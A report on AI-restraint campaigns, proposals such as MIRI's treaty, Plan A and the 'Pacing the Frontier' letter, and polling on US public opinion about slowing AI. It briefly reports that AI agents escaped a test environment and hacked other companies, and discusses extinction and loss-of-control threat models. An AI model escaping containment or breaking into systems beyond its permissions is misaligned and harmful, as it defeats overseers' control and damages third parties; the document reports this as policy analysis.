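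*Campaign for AI Safety* began a few months later and was less cautious. Its founder, who ran a market research company, had only recently begun to take the risk seriously. When reporters at a White House press conference laughed after one of them asked about Yudkowsky's warnings, the founder concluded that public understanding was missing. At first, the campaign was only him and his wife. He wanted a radical slowdown in AI capabilities, "unfathomable amounts of resources" for alignment research, and laws and treaties to keep the situation stable in the meantime.

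That list still included a safety programme of the kind Roko had wanted voters to support. Readers on LessWrong urged the founder to consult people in the field before acting. One asked how anybody would make sure that government money went to alignment and not to researchers who only called their work alignment. The founder agreed to consult others but said he didn't expect anyone to solve alignment soon, and that the best course was to stop progress on new capabilities indefinitely. This had become his main demand, and the safety programme was now secondary.

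Other campaigners found that how much they asked for affected who would support them. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, but Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but didn't ask for any restriction. TIME reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Executives were apparently more willing to acknowledge a risk of extinction than to accept a short pause.

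### MIRI asks for a halt

MIRI changed course more sharply than most. In 2013 Yudkowsky had described its mission as "just go do it", but from 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of its own research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that nobody can control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, so everyone would die no matter which company or country built it first. They want governments to agree to stop developing it.

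In 2008 Yudkowsky called a complete halt impossible. It looks somewhat less hopeless now because advanced AI depends on chips that only a few companies can make. If the governments that control those companies agreed, they could enforce the halt on almost everyone else. That would make the halt closer to a majoritarian strategy, though Yudkowsky estimated that those take decades.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares seek public support for a different purpose than Roko did. They want voters to make it possible to stop everyone, including people with good intentions. In 2026 some activists also argued against modest requests, pointing to SB 1047, a fairly mild safety bill that California's governor had vetoed in 2024. They reasoned that if the industry would fight even that bill, campaigners should instead work to make a pause politically plausible.

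### How could dislike of AI slow it down?

Public opinion might restrain AI companies even if no national law passes. In 2025 advocates described three ways this could happen. Public support could give people who already have leverage permission to use it, push companies to make promises, and create political resistance.

Permission builds through a loop in which journalists notice that readers resent an industry and write critical stories because they sell. These stories add to the resentment and make harsher criticism respectable, until an official or an insider who had kept quiet decides it is safe to act. The historical model is the American campaign against the trusts at the start of the 20th century, when investigative reporters prepared the public for Theodore Roosevelt's action against them. In an AI company, the insider might be an employee who leaks evidence of danger because they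 expect the public to take their side.

This assumes that insiders stay quiet because they fear a hostile reception. An employee may care more about their salary, a confidentiality agreement or the opinion of their colleagues. In the AI example that advocates use, they credit the AI safety community, rather than the general public, with encouraging people to leave OpenAI and speak out. If the approval of a few thousand like-minded people is enough, an insider doesn't need millions of sympathisers to speak out, although a leak would probably achieve more if the public were sympathetic.

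Companies also try to please the public, and some advocates think that even insincere promises are useful. A company with hostile customers makes a promise because it fears a backlash. Activists, investors and regulators can then hold the company to its promise, and managers may find it uncomfortable to keep saying one thing and doing another. Oil companies are the usual comparison. BP began to present itself as "Beyond Petroleum" in about 2001, and ExxonMobil published reports on climate risk in 2018 after years of resistance.

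This works only if outsiders can tell when a company breaks its promise and the company faces consequences for breaking it. Both are difficult if the work happens in a secret research project. The ExxonMobil result also depended heavily on shareholders, who had direct power over the company. A promise can even reduce pressure if people hear it and stop worrying. Advocates reply that the realistic alternative to BP's slogan was no change, which may be true but sets a low standard for success.

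Friction is the most plausible of the three, because public opinion is often better at stopping things than at starting them. Public opposition helped save the Affordable Care Act from repeal in Donald Trump's first term and helped defeat the Keystone XL oil pipeline. With AI, residents can object to a data centre, a city can ban facial recognition, as San Francisco and Boston did, and a state attorney general can open an investigation that voters will like. Even a failed measure can lead companies to spend more on safety, because they see that an ambitious politician might try again.

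They may also spend more on public relations or build their data centres elsewhere. Local opposition can also focus on systems that matter little to superintelligence. A ban on facial recognition, for example, has little effect on the training of a more general system. Friction slows superintelligence only if it affects the chips, electricity, money or staff that the leading companies need.

Local opposition to data centres could affect a safety programme too. A government laboratory trying to build a safe superintelligence would need data centres, and neighbours who object to the noise and the electricity bills won't necessarily make an exception for it. People can also be hostile to AI without believing that superintelligence is dangerous. Some of AI's fiercest critics think superintelligence is a story companies tell to make their products sound impressive. They might vote against a data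 centre but have no reason to support a treaty or pay for alignment research.

### A halt with a way out

The main proposals for a halt allow it to end. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The public therefore has to support the ban now, and developers would need its consent to build superintelligence later.

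*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, describes what a prohibition might look like and includes the full text of an example agreement with detailed commentary. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until researchers had found and applied adequate safeguards, which could take decades.

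The proposal acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might expose sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would lose money. Voters who don't believe in the danger would see no benefit in return for these losses, and those who do believe in it would have to keep trusting a rival government through several changes of leadership.

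### Plan A: slow down, then build

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments slow AI down and later build superintelligence. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between companies and countries ends in disaster.

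Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

1. In the late 2020s, alarming incidents convince the US government that it has lost control of events. It proposes a joint regime to China, which is behind in the race and would gain from an enforced tie.
2. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. The planners think they could find 98.5% of them. The chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect.
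3. Companies continue to train AI under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same pace.
4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at the level of the best human experts. AIs of this level, under heavy guard, spend years working on alignment.
5. When people are confident that the AIs share human goals, they give them the final say over dangerous matters such as nuclear weapons. Human governments keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows.

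Plan A combines restraint with a safety programme. Its slowdown allows time for research that ends in a superintelligence, which makes it the closest recent equivalent to what the Friendly AI advocates hoped for. However, two governments and many companies do the work instead of one small team. *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends that they work in the open, with almost every algorithm, experiment and training run visible to the public at once.

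Plan A's proponents prefer it to a full halt, which they call Plan S, mainly because they expect any agreement to break down eventually. Alexander points to nuclear arms control, where the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, so a hidden project would need less equipment each year. The choice between the two plans depends on how long a deal would last and whether somewhat more capable AIs would help researchers with safety or simply add to the danger. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes them as saying that the best versions of Plan S also resume development once the world has had several years to prepare.

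Lack of support remains the plan's main weakness. In their write-up of a podcast interview with lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

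The scenario assumes that American leaders make good decisions, so it gives little detail on how anyone would persuade them. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, further AI shocks and anxiety about jobs increase public demand for action without a campaign. Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change comes only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. This reverses the order of the opinion-first strategy, because advocates write the programme first and then wait for events to produce public support.

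A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would respond as the scenario needs. The reader wrote that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues and wouldn't see why AI required a deal with China. If AI became a leading election issue, the reader expected the simplest proposal to win, and thought that would be for the government to take over the AI companies. Voters who dislike the companies might find this satisfying, but nationalisation alone would change who runs the race without slowing it.

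Supporters of Plan A also have nothing specific to campaign for. *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* asks which bill a citizen could urge their representative to support. The person who replied named none, argued that political momentum favoured a full pause, and called the planned handover to AI "indescribably abhorrent". This is only one person's reaction, but it shows how support for restraint can turn into opposition to a safety programme.

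### Manhattan, Apollo and CERN

Calls for a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme can have opposite aims. In 2010, McGinnis cited the Moon landings to show that the United States could pay for research into friendly AI. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Either project would need a large budget and political backing, and a voter might not notice the difference. A campaign that teaches people only that AI is powerful, as Karnofsky feared, would probably help the race to AGI more than the safety research.

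A national project of this kind needs voters' money and trust, but it doesn't require them to accept limits on the technology or rely on a foreign government. That makes it easier to win support for the project than for a treaty. The project may also be less safe than a treaty, because other countries are likely to respond with projects of their own.

An international laboratory would avoid some of this rivalry. CERN's member states share the cost of its particle accelerators and publish the results openly, and a similar body for AI could bring the best safety researchers together. In 2011, a LessWrong member proposed a semi-covert project modeled on CERN's international structure. Voters would have to pay for a laboratory that might be in another country and share its discoveries with competitors.

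A laboratory also has no power over anyone outside it. CERN doesn't need that power, because nobody else's collider could cause a global catastrophe. With an AI laboratory, either it would have to finish before less careful companies did, or governments would have to hold those companies back. Plan A relies on governments and has no central laboratory. Existing companies keep building AI, and each country regulates its own companies while the other countries check that it does.

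### "Pacing the Frontier"

By the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies were asking governments to help restrain AI development. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt.

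A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

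Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter and many signatories' reasons for signing in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. In an early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter.

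The three most detailed restraint proposals differ widely in what they would require.

| Proposal | Powers | Cost | What voters would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Limits on training runs, chip tracking, bans on some research | Loss of the US lead, possible leaks, losses for industry and markets | No more capable AI for years, perhaps decades |
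| Plan A | Control of chips, inspections, a capability ceiling, open research | Single-digit billions for the first verification hardware, then perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre | Foreign inspectors, the loss of most paid jobs, eventual handover of some powers to AI |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None yet, only the development of tools | No figure | Public spending on preparation |

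The figures for Plan A cover only the equipment for checking compliance. They leave out the social disruption of a scenario in which, according to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The plan would give everyone a share of the new wealth, but a campaign would still have to explain the job losses to people who now work for a living.

"Pacing the Frontier" depends least on voters. It could go ahead as a modest research programme that hardly anyone notices, and its supporters are mostly trying to persuade elites. Their reasons for signing also test the idea that public hostility makes it easier for insiders to speak out. The signatories whom Mowshowitz quotes mention the speed of progress, competitive pressure and the need for preparation. None of them mentions public opinion, and one OpenAI employee expected followers to disapprove. Public concern may still have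 made signing easier, but the signatories' explanations suggest they were responding to what they saw at work.

Soares thought the statement too soft. He objected to the opening promise of a "dramatically better future" and to the phrase "emerging risks", which was so vague that a reader could take it to mean hacking while a signatory took it to mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but approved of this because it let more people sign. One signatory said governments might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another promised to fight a permanent pause and looked forward to a galaxy with many superintelligences.

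Some employees soon went further in public. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

Tools for pacing AI would suit both signatories, since a government could use them for a short delay, a long ban or a programme like Plan A. The signatories do not have to choose among these yet, but voters would have to once the tools existed, and they would not know from a promise to slow AI down what the extra time was for.

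## How has public opinion on AI moved, and what does it favour?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and since 2023 pollsters have found majority support for some kind of restraint. They have asked much less often what people would accept once AI had slowed down.

Vox reported that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, based on a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. In autumn 2025, 2,000 adults answered questions about "superhuman AI" after reading a short description of it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition.

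Polls became more frequent in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports surveys of largely the same people in late winter and again in summer. Four large polls followed within a month in the autumn. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) each report one from September, and Reuters and Ipsos ran a third that month. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the fourth, which ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos ran in October.

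| Date | Poll and sample of US adults | Question in brief | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI Policy Institute/YouGov, via Vox, 1,118 | Should regulation actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes | Restraint |
| 29 September–5 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2,000 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% only with proof of safety, or never | Restraint, and partly consent |
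| 17 February–20 March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,330 | What will AI's impact on the US be over ten years? | 42% negative, 17% positive | Worry |
| 16 June–19 July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 | Same question | 39% negative, 18% positive | Worry |
| 16–18 September 2026 | CBS News/YouGov, 2,051 | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely | Restraint |
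| September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 | Would a slowdown be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad | Restraint |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, 2,140 | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | Worry about pace |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, 2,140 | Should government make it a priority to keep AI under human control? | About 8 in 10 say this is extremely or very important | Restraint |
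| 9–13 October 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, via The Pulse of NH, 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good | Worry |

The figures of 63% in 2023, 64% in 2025 and 64% in 2026 come from different questions, so they don't establish a steady majority on any one issue. The 2023 question was about preventing superintelligence, the 2025 question was about when to allow it, and the 2026 question was about the speed of AI in general. Someone annoyed by chatbots in every app could say AI is moving too fast without having an opinion on superintelligence.

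Fear of extinction is just as hard to track this way. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. In the October 2026 poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. A person can be concerned about a risk without thinking it is high, so the lower figure doesn't mean the fear has faded. According to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, poll results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask.

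### Has opinion changed?

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by repeating a question in the same words. Gallup and Bentley University have one of the longer series, on whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share choosing more harm was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A campaigner could cite the rise since 2025 as evidence that the public is quickly turning against AI, but the share is about the same as it was in 2023.

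The share of adults who see more harm did not rise overall between 2023 and 2026, but among people aged 18 to 29 it rose from 30% to 47%. If this group makes up about a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must have dropped from roughly 42% to 37%.

Views of AI have also worsened recently in other polling series. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day life, while 38% expected more good. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share expecting harm had grown by the following March. In 2020, 2024 and 2026, the health research group Research!America asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its risks, and more people now choose the risks (*As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts*, 2026). The risks in the statement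 are job loss, loss of privacy and abuse of data, so this trend doesn't measure opinion on superintelligence.

The trend from 2023 to 2025 is less clear. Gallup's figure for harm fell by nine points, yet *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* found people more worried about AI in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Both findings can be true, because someone who starts using a chatbot at work may find it helpful and also begin to worry about their job.

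Americans are also more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. Worldwide, the share of people who think AI products offer more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*. In a survey of nine countries, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* adds that more than 40% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or had no view on AI's merits. An international agreement would need the support of some of these governments, and many of their voters have not made up their minds.

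The largest short-term change is in opposition to local data centres. Between late winter and summer 2026, the share of Americans who would oppose new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Over the same four months, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell by about two points, which is within the margin of error, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by two and a half points, which is also too small to count as a change.

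### When is a change larger than chance?

In September 2026, Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect, up from 36% a month earlier. The increase may not reflect a change in opinion, because Ipsos interviewed different people each time, and two random samples rarely give the same result even when the public's views haven't changed.

The standard error of the difference measures how much the gap between two samples typically varies by chance. Suppose both samples had 1,277 people. That was the size in September, and the two organisations' monthly political poll in June had 1,262, according to Ipsos (2026). The calculation is then:

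√(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the observed rise of 3 points runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, so it includes no change. If opinion had not changed, two samples of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time.

The rise may still be real. A pollster would need about 2,000 people in each month, or several more months of increases, to distinguish a 3-point rise from chance. With samples of 1,277, a change would have to be nearly 4 points to pass the usual significance test.

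The uncertainty is often larger in practice, because pollsters weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population. Annenberg's weighting multiplies the variance by 1.67. The same factor would raise the standard error in the Reuters/Ipsos example from 1.9 to about 2.5 points.

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, so changes in their answers can't be due to different people being sampled. Their opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points on average (confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), which is too large to be explained by chance.

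### Did fear of losing control fall by half?

In 2026 an advocate of a campaign about everyday harms wrote that public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that studies how to get people involved in AI policy. If this were true, it would be strong evidence against the opinion-first strategy, because advocates began warning the general public about extinction during those years.

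Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) doesn't match the claim of a fall over two years. It announced the results of a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, interviewed in June 2025. A survey from a single month can't show such a fall without a comparison to an earlier survey that used the same question.

Four months after the announcement, two of the foundation's staff and two co-authors wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about loss of control was "holding steady", with around 60% of people concerned in various polls. They also argue that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. A collapse in concern would have been their best evidence for this, so they had good reason to mention one if they had seen it.

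The drop from 67% to 36% therefore looks like a mistake, perhaps from comparing two differently worded questions. The claim that concern held steady isn't firmly established either, because it also draws on several polls instead of one repeated question. The paper acknowledges that some pollsters have found declining concern about AI harms. It also found that people in the five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, which is more damaging for campaigners.

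### What moved it?

The release of ChatGPT is the most obvious possible cause of the shift in public opinion on AI, and one survey happened to run both before and after it. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to about 500 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and again in May and June 2023. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share expecting AI's overall impact to be negative by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%. Both changes are far larger than chance would explain in samples of this size.

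The respondents were local politicians, so the survey is better evidence of elite opinion than of voters' opinion. It also can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT. Between the two rounds, Bing Chat alarmed journalists, and Yoshua Bengio and others called for a six-month pause. The heads of the main AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI while the second round was under way. Hatz and her colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

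It's also unclear how using AI affects people's opinion of it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of adults had tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Gallup's measure of harm worsened during roughly the same period. But Annenberg found that only 29% of frequent users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. Surveys that don't follow individuals as they start using AI can't show which.

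The evidence for fear about jobs is stronger. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, and the share who see more harm than good in AI rose by eight points. Among adults under 30, the share who expect job losses rose by 13 points and the share who see AI as harmful rose by 11. CBS News also found that people who think AI will take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% feared AI could put them or someone they live with out of work.

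But jobs can't be the whole explanation. Gallup's figure for harm fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025 even though expectations about jobs barely changed, so something else must have made people more relaxed about AI. The link between the two views also doesn't show which comes first, because someone who already distrusts AI companies will readily believe that their products destroy jobs.

Data centres are the one cause that the surveys can partly separate from the others. Opposition to them jumped in 2026 while general expectations of AI stayed the same, so the dispute had not turned people against AI as a whole, at least by July, and growing pessimism about AI did not cause the jump. Even among frequent AI users, 60% now oppose a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users. Most opponents don't want data centres built elsewhere either. In October, 66% of Americans opposed new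 ones anywhere in the country, compared with 72% who opposed one in their own community.

The effect of the 2026 incidents on public opinion is harder to assess. Annenberg finished its summer interviews on 19 July, two days before OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked into other companies. Those interviews are a good baseline, but measuring the effect requires another round with the same questions. The monthly Reuters/Ipsos series covers some of the later period, and its three-point rise could be chance. In October 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, more than for any other danger in the poll. Without an earlier answer to the same question, we can't tell whether that concern has risen.

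The public heard warnings from company leaders at about the same time as news of the incidents. If a voter heard in September that an AI had escaped and that AI executives wanted to slow down, neither the voter nor a pollster can tell which worried the voter more. To separate the two effects, researchers would need an experiment in which some people read only about the incidents and others only about the warnings.

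The only evidence on the effect of advocacy in these years is indirect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that very few people searched the web for "AI extinction", even after the open letters of 2023 and the British government's AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Searches measure curiosity, not opinion, so this doesn't prove that the letters failed, but it suggests that a few news stories about particular deaths drew more people to the subject than years of warnings about human extinction. Advocates may also have had an effect that polls would miss, for example by persuading journalists and executives whom the public later listened to.

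Most people probably couldn't trace their views on AI to a single cause. A 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was self-driving trucks taking his job, then brought up the film *Terminator* and said he couldn't do anything to control how AI develops (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times).

### Democrats and Republicans

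In 2023 some advocates feared that AI would become a partisan issue like climate change. Three years later the parties clearly differ, but they still lean the same way on most questions about restraining AI.

| Autumn 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 24% |
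| Government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 54% |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | 81% | 58% |

The row on the pace of AI comes from AP-NORC, and the other rows come from the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll. Republicans are split on whether AI is good for society, with 51% saying it is. More than half want more regulation, even though Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". AP-NORC also found that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats want the government to keep AI under human control. They differ more on protecting the environment and competing with other countries.

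The gap between the parties doesn't seem to be growing. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, the gap on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI fell from 24 points to 22. On local data centres it fell from 18 to 15, because opposition rose faster among Republicans than among Democrats. Both changes are too small to prove that the parties are coming together. For a typical Reuters/Ipsos poll, the margin of error is about 5 points for each party and about 7 for the gap between them.

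Hatz and her colleagues surveyed local officials and found that the partisan gap in support for AI regulation fell from 32 points to 16 after ChatGPT's release. Support among Republican officials rose from 43% to 68%. The researchers expect the narrower gap to help bipartisan efforts to pass AI legislation. They also cite research suggesting that people tend to form opinions on polarised issues in line with their own party's politicians.

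Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither to do a good job, while ABC/Post/Ipsos found 49%. The gap probably reflects the answer options rather than a loss of trust in the two weeks between the polls. AP-NORC also let respondents say they trusted both parties equally, and nearly 2 in 10 did.

### Wanting restraint and wanting a project

Polls about worry are by far the most common, and they are the least useful for judging a safety programme's prospects. Many of these worries would remain even if researchers solved the control problem. In October, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. A superintelligence that did exactly what its makers wanted could still do most people's work. Even in the Plan A scenario, which ends well, most people lose their jobs. Voters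 who mainly fear unemployment may therefore find a safe superintelligence as unwelcome as an unsafe one.

Public opinion most clearly favours restraint. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about four people welcomed a slowdown for every one who didn't. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% favour an immediate pause in advanced AI until there is proof of its safety. Very few people in CBS News' poll wanted to stop AI completely, which is compatible with support for a pause that can end and applies only to the most advanced systems. Public First's *What does the public* lists a ban on new AI research among the few policies that more Americans considered a bad idea than a good one.

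Polls about competition with China have given mixed results. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked about it in five ways, and each time most people rejected the argument that America should build powerful AI before China does. For example, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind, while 14% disagreed. But in September 2026, CBS News found that most people think the United States must develop AI faster than China.

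The difference in wording is enough to explain much of the contrast, though Americans may also have changed their minds. The 2023 question describes a restriction and presents China as its drawback. Most people will say yes if asked simply whether their country should be ahead. In AP-NORC's poll, where China was one priority among several, slightly fewer than half thought competing with it was highly important. A campaign for restraint can expect majority support until opponents bring up China. After that, support will depend a good deal on who words the question.

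Pollsters have asked little about public spending. Increasing government funding for AI research was another policy that more people disliked than liked in Public First's survey. This is weak evidence about support for a safety programme, because "AI research" could mean making AI safer or making it more powerful, and people who want AI to slow down have good reason to oppose funding the second.

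In Roko's original version of the strategy, voters would make research funding possible. Seventeen years later, there is strong evidence that Americans want the government to control AI, but very little evidence on whether they would pay for the research that control requires.

Support for building a superintelligence is even lower. Only 23% of Americans told Public First that trying to create one is a good idea, and 44% hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying. In the 2023 poll, 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. Some of the 63% may have wanted only a delay, because PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* says the question was about "delaying" it.

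The Future of Life Institute's figure of 64% is similarly ambiguous, because it combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it is proven safe with people who would never allow it. The survey's results on "expert-level" AI, a less powerful kind, give a rough way to separate them. For that kind, 40% wanted a halt until there was proof of safety and control, and 17% wanted nobody ever to develop it. People who would never accept expert-level AI would presumably reject superhuman AI too. If so, at least 17 of the 64 percentage points come from permanent opponents, and at most 47 from people whom proof of safety could win over.

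Even those 47 points wouldn't amount to support for a project. Producing the proof takes money, computers and probably experiments on increasingly capable systems. A respondent who wants no superhuman AI without proof hasn't said whether the government should pay for this work, or how much danger would be acceptable while it is done.

No published poll appears to have asked people whether they would support a public project to build a safe superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute asked the nearest question, which was who should decide the course of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a very close second, while people placed much less trust in AI companies and their leaders. Respondents may trust scientists with this decision because they expect them to decide against building superintelligence, so the result is only weak evidence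 of support for an international laboratory modelled on CERN.

A useful poll would describe a specific project, including who would run it, what it would cost and how it would affect jobs. It would include separate questions about paying for safety research and about building the system. It would also need to measure support again after telling people that a mistake could be permanent, because support that disappears then wouldn't survive a real campaign.

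## Can deliberate messages change what people think about AI risk?

Pollsters can detect a change in opinion but can seldom tell whether campaigners caused it. Researchers can test a message's effect more directly by questioning people before and after they hear it, or by giving it to one randomly chosen group and comparing that group with another. Several teams have tested warnings about AI in these ways. Most of the warnings made people more worried, but usually only a little, and there is almost no evidence that the worry lasts.

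### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI might kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then interviewed him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees anonymously before and after the discussion, and could match the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

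The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The size of the change depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

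| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern would be encouraging for an opinion-first campaign, because most of the public are new to the argument. But the newcomers at Harvard, unlike people who happen to see an advertisement, had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. They also arrived with estimates about as high as everyone else's. The fall among experts is weak evidence because it comes from only two people.

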